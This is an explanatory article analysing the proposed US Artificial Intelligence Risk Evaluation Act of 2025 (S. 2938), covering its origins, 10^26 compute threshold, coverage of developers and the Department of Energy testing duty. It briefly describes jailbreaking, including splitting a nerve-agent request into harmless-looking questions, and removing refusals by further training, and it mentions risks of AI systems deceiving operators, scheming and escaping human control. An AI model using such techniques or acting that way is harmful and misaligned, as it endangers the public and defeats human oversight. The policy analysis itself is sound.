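# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and its proposed Department of Energy testing program

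## Background: how the bill came about

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of the AI systems that use the most computing power to take part in a federal testing program before releasing them. The Department of Energy would run the program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. As of December 2026, the bill had not become law. In mid-2026, the latest formal step listed on Modern Action's page *Contact Congress about S. 2938* was still the bill's referral to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced.

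### Some terms, and how a Senate bill moves

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers count it in "integer or floating-point operations", meaning calculations on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part. The key figure for this bill is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to perform that many. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. However, two models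 with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

Model weights are the values those parameters have when training ends. Anyone with a copy can run the model and can usually train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Companies that sell access to their models mostly keep the weights private, so a legal power to demand them is substantial.

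Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as a search for vulnerabilities, which is accurate but incomplete, because Hawley and Blumenthal want red teams "with expertise comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". Much of the work is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. A tester might ask for the recipe of a nerve agent, be refused, and then split the recipe into twenty harmless-looking chemistry questions.

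A new Senate bill goes to a committee, and most bills never leave it. The committee's chair largely decides which bills its members consider. If they vote in favor of a bill, it goes on the full Senate's calendar of pending business. Debate there can continue indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so most legislation needs 60 votes and therefore support from both parties (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override his veto.

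Sponsors can get around some of this by attaching the text to a larger bill that Congress is likely to pass anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers trying to attach rules on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Either way, the text has to pass within a single Congress, which lasts two years. S. 2938 belongs to the 119th Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill still pending then lapses. A senator can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee.

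### The 2023 framework

Hawley and Blumenthal had been working together on AI before they wrote this bill. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On 8 September that year, the two announced a framework for a future AI law (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). It was an outline of about a page, with no statutory language. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year.

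The senators first asked for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Under the full text, reproduced in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and proposals, companies would have to register with this body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit companies seeking licenses and would track AI's economic effects, including its effects on employment. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules because the senators worried about people moving back and forth between the regulator and the industry.

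The framework proposes much more than S. 2938 does, but it is vaguer. It leaves open whether a company would need the license to train a model or only to release it. It also contains no measure of size, so coverage would have depended on the word "sophisticated", whereas the later bill uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

In the rest of the page, the senators proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. They asked for export controls on advanced models and hardware, watermarks on deepfakes, a public database of models and incidents, and a right to human review when an AI system makes a decision against someone. Hardly any of this is in the 2025 bill. Some of it went into a separate bill on the consumer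 data that companies use for training, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which Nextgov reported the same two senators introduced in July 2025.

### The executive order and its 10^26 line

President Joe Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after the senators' announcement. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal departments. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can only use powers that existing law gives the president.

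In section 4.2 of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. He instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models: what training they were doing or planning, who held the weights and how they were protected, and what their red teams had found. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order required companies only to report, not to get approval before releasing a model.

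Section 4.1(b) of Biden's order told the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for evaluating AI models, along with testbeds, which are facilities where engineers can try out a technology under controlled conditions. At a minimum, the tools had to be able to show whether a model's output could amount to a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or a threat to critical infrastructure or energy security. The order thus gave the Department of Energy much of the work on testing for weapons risks, while the reports about large models went to another department. Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed putting both in the Department of Energy.

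President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. This ended the only general federal requirement to tell the government about a large training run. A later president can revoke an executive order but not a statute, which seems to be a fair argument for a statute, whatever one thinks of this bill. S. 2938 uses the order's threshold for large training runs in almost the same words, but leaves out the lower threshold for biological models. The bill contains no explanation of where the figure comes from.

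### The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024

Between the order and its revocation, two other senators tried to write a version of the Energy Department's role into law. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced S. 4664, the Department of Energy AI Act, on 10 July 2024. MeriTalk's *New Senate Bill Aims to Advance AI at Energy Dept* quotes Manchin as arguing that the Department and its national laboratories were "ready and able" to take on the work.

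The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* was mostly a research bill. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, set up at least eight AI research centers in the national laboratories, and had the Department hire and train at least 500 new researchers. But section 4(c) was closer to S. 2938. It would have required the Secretary to run a program to "evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" from AI systems, in consultation with the heads of the defense, homeland security, intelligence and commerce agencies. The Secretary would first have drawn up a taxonomy of the risks that bore on the Department's missions.

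Manchin and Murkowski named seven risks that the taxonomy had to include. Most are to be expected from the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile, such as help with nuclear weapons information, help with chemical or biological threats, and malware against critical infrastructure. The last two are a little surprising in an energy bill from mid-2024: an AI system's ability to deceive its human operator or work against the operator's goals, and its ability to act autonomously in ways that conflict with what people intended. The 2025 bill includes similar risks, which it calls "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario".

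Manchin and Murkowski's bill imposed no duty on the companies. It directed the Secretary to "seek to establish partnerships" with private firms and to protect whatever information they chose to share. A developer could therefore have withheld its model from the Department, and section 4(c) does not explain how the government would then have evaluated it. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) accordingly classifies the act as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

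According to the U.S. Senate's *S. 4664* (2024), Manchin's committee reported the bill with an amendment on 21 November 2024, and it went on the Senate calendar as number 631. That is further than S. 2938 had got by mid-2026. But the full Senate had not passed S. 4664 when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so the bill lapsed.

### A testing institute changes its name

By then, the Commerce Department already had a body for testing AI models, which the Biden administration had launched as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center has no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A secretary could therefore change its name and emphasis without congressional approval,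 and presumably could close it the same way. There was also no law requiring developers to give the center their models.

A month later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of guardrails, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. The two senators, one of them from the president's party, were therefore proposing compulsory testing while the executive branch was moving the other way.

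### The introduction of the bill

Hawley's office announced the bill on the day he introduced it, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Hawley said that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", and that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI". He proposed testing and oversight "so Congress and the American people can be better informed about potential risks".

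Blumenthal said AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", often without basic testing. He said the bill would put a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, and give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI while avoiding many of the pitfalls.

These arguments call for different remedies. A program that collects data makes sense if nobody outside the companies knows enough. But if companies are selling unsafe products, one would expect a safety standard that products must meet, and S. 2938 does not contain one. The promise to inform the public is also hard to find in the text, which provides for classified testing and for reports to developers and Congress.

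The bill also has a great deal about AI systems escaping human control, which neither senator's statement mentions. The sponsors were more open about this in a memo they shared with the press. According to the memo, quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the program would collect data on "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries".

Section 2 of the bill explains the program's purpose in two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. Congress would declare that fast-advancing AI brings both opportunities and significant risks, and that "as artificial intelligence advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" the country must have a secure testing program. By writing "as" rather than "if", Hawley and Blumenthal seem to treat that advance as expected. Under the second part, the program is meant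 to give Congress the data and lessons it needs for federal oversight of AI, so that regulatory decisions rest on "empirical testing", and to enable Congress to protect American citizens.

The senators' 2023 framework called for a licensing regime and a new oversight body at once. Under S. 2938, the government would test AI systems first, and the Secretary of Energy would then recommend to Congress what licensing requirements to adopt and whether they called for a new agency. It is debatable whether the senators were retreating or just being patient. Somebody who opposed licensing in 2023 could vote for this bill without changing their mind about licensing, but they would have to accept compulsory testing.

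The sponsors did not explain in their launch statements or in the bill why they chose the Department of Energy, and neither Axios nor FedScoop reported a reason. The closest thing to an argument for the choice is in the findings of the 2024 act, which Manchin and Murkowski wrote for their own purposes. They cited the Department's 17 national laboratories, with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, its record of building the country's leading supercomputers, and the classified computing systems it uses to maintain the nuclear stockpile. Those classified systems would suit a program of classified tests, and Hawley and Blumenthal may have had them in mind, but this is a guess.

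Although the sponsors chose the Department of Energy to run the program, S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was not a sponsor. Manchin's act had gone to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, which he chaired.

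## Which AI systems and developers the bill covers

Three of the fifteen definitions in Section 3 of the bill determine who would be subject to the Department of Energy's program. An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is an AI system trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A covered developer is a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise give access to it outside the developer's custody.

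The bill defines an advanced AI system by the amount of computation used to train it, not by what it can do. The definition contains no test for superintelligence, although MeriTalk described the covered systems as "such as those that may attain superintelligence". The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" separately, only as something the program must study. The definition of an advanced AI system would therefore include a weather-forecasting model trained with 2×10^26 operations but not a much smaller model that could break into a bank's computers.

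### Which models pass 10^26

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the six in the formula.

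If a developer trains a model with 10^12 (one trillion) parameters on 2×10^13 (20 trillion) tokens, its training compute C is 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13, or 1.2×10^26, so the bill covers the model. The bill does not cover a model with 4×10^11 parameters trained on 1.5×10^13 tokens, because its C is 3.6×10^25, about a third of the threshold.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. A sparse model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold, seventeen times as many as the trillion-parameter model above. With 30 trillion tokens, it would reach only about 9×10^24 operations, however many parameters it had in total. A developer could build a very large sparse model and stay far below the threshold without trying to avoid the law.

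Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch can do the arithmetic above when it knows a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. Otherwise it may multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, or infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

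| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (operations) | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | Below |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | Below |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | Probably below |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | Above |
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5×10^26 | Above |

The most recent figure is for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train it, at a cost of $490 million.

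Several of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, a range that includes the bill's threshold. When it tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the true value for GPT-4.5 could be 1.4×10^26.

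Reason (2025) named OpenAI and xAI as examples of developers the bill would cover. That seems right for xAI, but it was less obvious for OpenAI when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, because Epoch AI concluded that the newer GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused more on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. If both estimates are right, OpenAI's best model at the time was exempt. However, a company needs only one system above the compute threshold to become a covered developer, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

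The leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute. In September of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. The newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November 2026, compare the abilities of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but give no training compute for either. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so it would be surprising if these models used less than 10^26 operations. But nobody outside the companies can show that they exceeded that figure, and the bill does not separately require developers to report a model's total training compute.

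### Changing the threshold

The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system" by submitting a rule to Congress. The definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving the rule, which requires the same steps as a bill, including the president's signature. An agency's rule normally takes effect unless Congress acts to stop it, but under this bill the threshold stays at 10^26 if Congress does nothing. The bill provides no fast track for the vote, so the resolution would presumably need the usual 60 votes in the Senate.

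If a company released a model trained with 4×10^25 operations in the program's second year, the Secretary could not order the company to take part, even if the model were as good at finding software vulnerabilities as the models the Department had been testing. The Secretary could draft a rule lowering the threshold to 3×10^25, for example, but would then have to send it to Congress and wait for Congress to act.

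Congress can already change the compute threshold by passing a law, so the procedure adds little legal power. Its main use would be to give Congress a considered draft written by the department that had done the testing. The Secretary could propose a test based on what models can do rather than on compute, or a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in Biden's 2023 order.

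Other measures left more of the definition to officials. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares three of them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can amend that threshold by a "delegated act", without new legislation. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its figures from 2027. Biden's order left the lasting definition to the Commerce Department.

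The stricter rule has some merit because it prevents a Secretary from unilaterally extending compulsory testing to thousands of companies, or raising the threshold until no company has to take part. But a fixed number would cover more and more models over a seven-year program. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, and Grok-3 exceeded it in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030.

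Even these counts may be too low for the bill's purposes. Epoch AI counted only new training runs, so that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training V3 further, appear as one model. Under the bill an AI system is "a particular model, program, or tool", and on that wording R1 and V3 look like two systems. (Whether either is big enough is another matter.)

### What counts as training

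The bill does not specify which operations count toward the total. Biden's order did not either, and Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether its total included fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The EU's AI Act is clearer. Its threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which, according to a recital, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

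Reinforcement learning is probably the easiest case because it is training in any ordinary sense. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into running the model to produce the attempts. That computation seems to count too, even if a developer objects that it isn't training, because the bill defines "computing power" as resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models.

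Whether reinforcement learning counts toward the bill's computing threshold matters more than it once did. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The bill's wording may make no difference to xAI, since Grok 3 was already well over the threshold. But a company that uses 7×10^25 operations for initial training and 5×10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a covered system only if both count.

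Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), gave three reasons for leaving fine-tuning and other post-training out of the compute count. Research linking compute to performance had looked only at initial training, fine-tuning used relatively little compute, and it was impractical to measure because other companies often did it, many times over. The xAI figures have weakened the claim that post-training uses little compute. Measurement still seems impractical for the thousands of small adjustments that customers make, but a frontier developer can presumably measure its own reinforcement learning.

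To separate ordinary fine-tuning from what is effectively a new training run, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations, stops, and later "fine-tunes" it on general data with another 2×10^25. Neither run exceeds 10^26, but together they come to 1.1×10^26. The second run is 22% of the first, so it would count. They based the 15% figure on a published scaling law, under which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error on test data by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement one can reliably detect.

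S. 2938 has no such cutoff. The more natural reading is to add the two runs, since both produced the finished model. But the developer could argue that the second run created a new system, trained with only 2×10^25 operations.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is a bigger gap. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models in one set of experiments matched ordinary ones while using 60% less compute, and some students have used a tenth of their teachers' compute. If a teacher took 3×10^26 operations and its student 10^25, the student would be exempt under the bill's plain wording, because its own training did not use more than 10^26. It would be a stretch to count the teacher's compute as well on the grounds that the developer trained the student "using" the teacher.

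*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for hard limits on AI training, sets out a stricter way to count compute. For a fine-tuned model, the developer adds together the compute used for the original training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of any data for it. For a distilled model, the developer also adds the compute used to train the teacher, so the student above would come to 3.1×10^26. This closes the gap, but it could bring in a great many small models. It could also be hard to apply when the student's developer has used another company's model as the teacher and does not know how much compute that company used.

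Failed experiments also use a lot of compute. In its work on GPT-5, Epoch AI used "training compute" to mean only the final run, and thought that OpenAI had probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if experiments were included. It drew the same distinction in its analysis of spending by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The bill's phrase "was trained using" fits the final run best, because an experiment may teach the engineers something but does not train the model they release.

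Lastly, a developer can improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. The threshold would not count this extra compute because answering a customer's question is not training, even though the bill's definition of "computing power" includes the power to run a model.

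### Who is a developer

The bill defines a covered developer with five verbs, which together cover far more than companies like xAI. Read literally, "codes" includes an individual engineer, because a "person" in federal law can be a human being or a company. Hawley and Blumenthal very likely did not intend to cover every programmer at OpenAI, and a court would probably treat the employer as the developer. Still, the bill does not exempt employees. It also does not exempt universities or small companies, which are covered if they develop the system for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

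The word "owns" would cover a company that buys an advanced AI system, or a whole AI laboratory, after someone else has done the training. It would also stop a developer from avoiding the program by transferring a finished model to a subsidiary that had never trained anything. Investors are presumably not covered, since a shareholder owns part of a company and not its models. It is less clear whether the word covers a bank that downloads a copy of a covered model and runs it on its own computers. The bank probably does not own the model if it has only a license to use it, but if it does own its copy, it might have to take part in the program as though it were a developer.

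The bill also leaves "substantially modifies" undefined, which creates a similar difficulty. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. For a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations, 0.01% is 1.2×10^22. A law firm might use that much compute to teach the model to draft contracts, and somebody else might use it to train the model to stop refusing requests about nerve agents. Both changes are equally trivial in terms of compute, but only removing the refusals looks substantial in terms of risk, and the bill does not indicate which measure to use.

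Under California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, while smaller changes would have created a "covered model derivative". A startup could have used these thresholds to determine whether its modified model was a new covered model, whereas under S. 2938 it would need advice from the Department of Energy or a lawyer. However, a rough numerical threshold would also have excluded changes that use little compute but make a model much more dangerous.

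### Release, open weights and foreign developers

The bill's definition of deployment covers more than the "consumer deployment" that Nextgov described. A developer also deploys a system when it sells access to businesses, gives an early version to a few partners, or publishes the system free of charge. Letting an outside security firm test a model before launch would seem to count too, if the firm gets access outside the developer's custody.

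The bill refers to providing "access to an advanced artificial intelligence system outside the custody of the developer". It is slightly unclear how this applies to the most common way of selling AI, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send in questions over the internet. The phrase covers these online services if "outside the custody" describes the access, but not if it describes the system, which stays with the developer. The first reading is much more plausible, because otherwise the bar on deployment would miss most of what the leading companies sell.

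The bill's definition of deployment expressly includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". Developers often publish only the weights, under a license with conditions, which some engineers would call "open-weight" rather than open-source. The distinction hardly matters here, since publishing the weights is a release either way. This kind of deployment is the hardest for a regulator to reverse, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

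Anyone who substantially modifies such a copy for commercial use could also become a covered developer. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that at the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Llama 3.1-405B, the largest released open-weight model with a compute figure in Epoch AI's table, is well below the 10^26 threshold, so modifying it would not make someone a covered developer. But if Meta had trained it with three times as much compute, the Department might have had to deal with thousands of developers, many of them hobbyists, with no rule for deciding which of their changes were substantial.

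The bill makes no exception for foreign developers. It uses the federal gun laws' definition of "interstate or foreign commerce", which includes commerce between a place in one state and any place outside that state. The bill therefore seems to cover a Chinese or French company that sells customers in Texas access to an advanced AI system, but not one that trains and sells a model entirely abroad. It is less clear whether the bill covers a foreign company that posts free weights online, where Americans can download them. The Department might also struggle to enforce the bill against a company with no American offices or assets.

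Some of these models could fall below the bill's compute threshold anyway. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, scoring as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The report's summary doesn't give the model's training compute. If a model of this kind is sparse enough to be trained with under 10^26 operations, its developer would have no obligations to the Department under the bill, wherever it was based.

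### Systems in training or used only inside a company

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, called the bill an exciting step. But the analyst wrote that it "misses the opportunity" to require disclosure before a company starts training a system or uses it internally. Without this disclosure, the government could not be sure what companies were building until they released it, and a dangerous enough system is a threat before then. AI agents did cause serious incidents in 2026 while companies were still testing them.

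The bill's supporters have also described its requirements as applying before deployment. Senator Josh Hawley's office said developers would have to submit information to the Department "before deploying their new technology". MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, put the testing "prior to deployment".

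The bill can be read more broadly. A person can become a covered developer "by taking steps to initiate a training run of the advanced artificial intelligence system", which may happen before the run begins. The duty to take part applies to "each" covered developer and does not mention plans to deploy. On this reading, a company joins the program when it prepares a run that will exceed 10^26 operations, and it must answer the Secretary's requests from then on.

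The bill's definition of an advanced AI system weighs against the broader reading, because it covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Before the training run, no such system exists, so nobody can be its developer. A lawyer for the broader reading would answer that courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and that this interpretation makes the words about initiating a training run pointless. But once a system exists, those words would still make clear that the person who started its training is among its developers, even if someone else designed it and a third party owns it.

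Suppose a company trains a model at a steady pace from 1 January to the end of April, using 3×10^26 operations in total. Its engineers use the model from May to September, and it sells access from October. On the broad reading, the company is covered from January, or earlier if ordering the chips counts as "taking steps". On the narrow reading, it could be covered from about 10 February, when the training run passes 10^26 operations, or from the end of April if a partly trained model is not yet a system that "was trained". The company is covered before October on both readings, although the press statements might suggest otherwise.

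The months of internal use are less of a gap than the analyst suggests, because the model has clearly had enough training by May. The company could still argue that a model it keeps to itself is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That would be hard to argue if the company intended to sell access later, and not easy if the model was writing software that the company sold nationwide.

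MIRI's analyst is right about the practical problem, though. A developer must hand over its materials "on request", and the Secretary cannot easily request the weights of a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. The bill does not expressly require developers to announce training runs. Its bar on deployment does not cover use inside the company, so a developer could use a model internally from the first day without telling the Department. The reporting duty in Biden's order would have dealt with this, but Hawley and Blumenthal left it out.

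## The duty to take part, the bar on deployment and the daily fine

Section 4 of S. 2938 contains nearly everything the bill would require of companies. Subsection (a) requires each covered developer to take part in the Department of Energy's program and to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials needed to run it. Subsection (b) forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system unless "that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (c) sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day that a person violates either subsection.

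The words "that person" tie compliance to the developer and not to a particular model. Suppose a company that already sells one covered model refuses to hand over the training data for another it is about to release. The company is then out of compliance and, on a literal reading, must stop selling the old model too, even if the Department already has all the information it wanted about that model.

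### What the Secretary may request

The Secretary can ask for any materials and information "necessary to carry out the program". The bill lists five kinds after the words "may include", so the list is not complete.

One is the system's underlying code, which would presumably include the software that trains the model and any filters that block dangerous questions before they reach it. Another is the training data. If a model knows a lot about viruses, evaluators could use the data to check whether it learned this from ordinary textbooks or from a collection assembled on purpose. The developer may have licensed some of the data on condition that it not share them, and the bill doesn't address what happens to such agreements.

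The model weights are the most valuable item. With a copy of them, the Department could run the model on its own computers, where the developer could not see the test questions. Its testers could also train away the model's refusals, as a thief might, to learn what it can do without them. If they had to use the developer's servers instead, the developer could watch every test, and they would need its permission to train the model further.

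The bill also lists "the interface engine or other implementation" of the system. "Interface engine" is not a standard term in AI engineering, and the drafters may have meant "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model to produce answers. "Other implementation" is probably broad enough to cover that. The last item is "detailed information" about training, architecture (how the model's parts fit together) or "other aspects" of the system. The Secretary could use this item to ask for a model's total training compute, which developers do not otherwise have to report.

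All of this depends on the Secretary making a request. A developer that has received none doesn't have to hand anything over, so a Secretary with little interest in the program could go years without obtaining any weights. A more active Secretary could make requests even after a release. If a company launched a model in March and refused a request for its weights in June, it would then be out of compliance, and continuing to sell access would be unlawful.

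### Participation and approval

The bill lets developers release a system only if they take part in the testing program and hand over materials, but it does not require the system to pass a test. It sets no safety standard, does not require an official to approve a release, and gives no deadline for a review. The only approval it mentions is Congress's vote on a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system".

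S. 2938 would let a developer that has given the Secretary everything she asked for release a model even if testing showed it to be dangerous. Suppose the Department's red team got usable instructions for a nerve agent from the model in four out of ten attempts. The Department would describe this in its report to the developer and could recommend safeguards, but the developer could release the model immediately and unchanged without violating the bill. A company with a harmless model could not lawfully release it while withholding a file that the Secretary had properly requested.

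Several press accounts described the bill as stricter than it is. Nextgov reported that developers could not release a model to consumers until it "meets the bill's required safety criteria", and that the fine would apply for every day a tool operated "without government clearance". The bill contains no such criteria and no clearance process. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* referred to "testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* mentioned "pre-market approvals", although most of that article follows the bill's text closely.

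Accounts closer to the sponsors' own description were more accurate. Senator Josh Hawley's office wrote that developers would have to "submit product information" before deploying, and FedScoop and MeriTalk reported much the same. Axios wrote that developers "could not deploy until complying with its requirements", and MacKenzie used nearly identical words. That is correct but easy to misread, since readers may think "requirements" means requirements for the model. The best short description is probably "disclosure before deployment", the phrase used by the analyst at MIRI.

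S. 2938 does not let the government block a model on safety grounds, and it provides no procedure for challenging the Department's decisions. In September 2026, some senators were working on a bill that would differ on both points. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarized a Reuters report, they wanted the government to be able to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

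### What it means to participate

Reason reported that Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That overstates what the text provides, but it has some basis because the bill never defines "participate".

On a narrow reading, a developer participates by joining the program and answering the Secretary's requests. Section 5 gives this reading some support because it requires the program to "offer" testing, and an offer can usually be declined. A developer might then hand over its materials but decline the tests. This may not help it much, because the Department can test the model without the company once it has the weights.

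On a broader reading, a developer participates only if it completes the tests. Hawley said that the bill would "guarantee common-sense testing", which is hard to reconcile with tests that companies can refuse. But if companies have to finish the tests before they can release anything, the missing deadline becomes a serious problem. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, noted that the bill provides no new funding, so developers could face a long wait. A Secretary could in practice veto a release by leaving the tests unfinished, without ever finding that the model was dangerous.

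The bill calls the program's containment protocols "recommended", so the argument that participating includes adopting them is weak.

The most plausible reading seems to be that a developer must cooperate with the tests but can release its model while they are still going on, since subsection (b) does not mention their completion. The Secretary would interpret the requirement first. The bill does not mention rules about participation, but an older law lets her make procedural rules for the Department's work, so she could publish steps for joining and a timetable for tests. If a developer objected, a court would decide. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges have had to decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency.

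Section 4 has no start date of its own, while the Secretary has 90 days to set up the program. Nobody can take part in a program that does not exist yet, so the bill, read literally, could force every covered model off the market for up to three months after the president signed it. A court would very likely hold that the duty begins when the program does. A similar problem arises seven years later, when the program terminates but nothing in section 4 expires.

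### The objection that this is already regulation

Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical plant security, accepted that the bill gives the Department no power of regulatory oversight, but objected that the duty to supply information and the penalty together create "a de facto regulatory scheme". He thought this scheme was certain to turn into active regulation, and pointed out that nothing in the bill would prohibit the Department from regulating.

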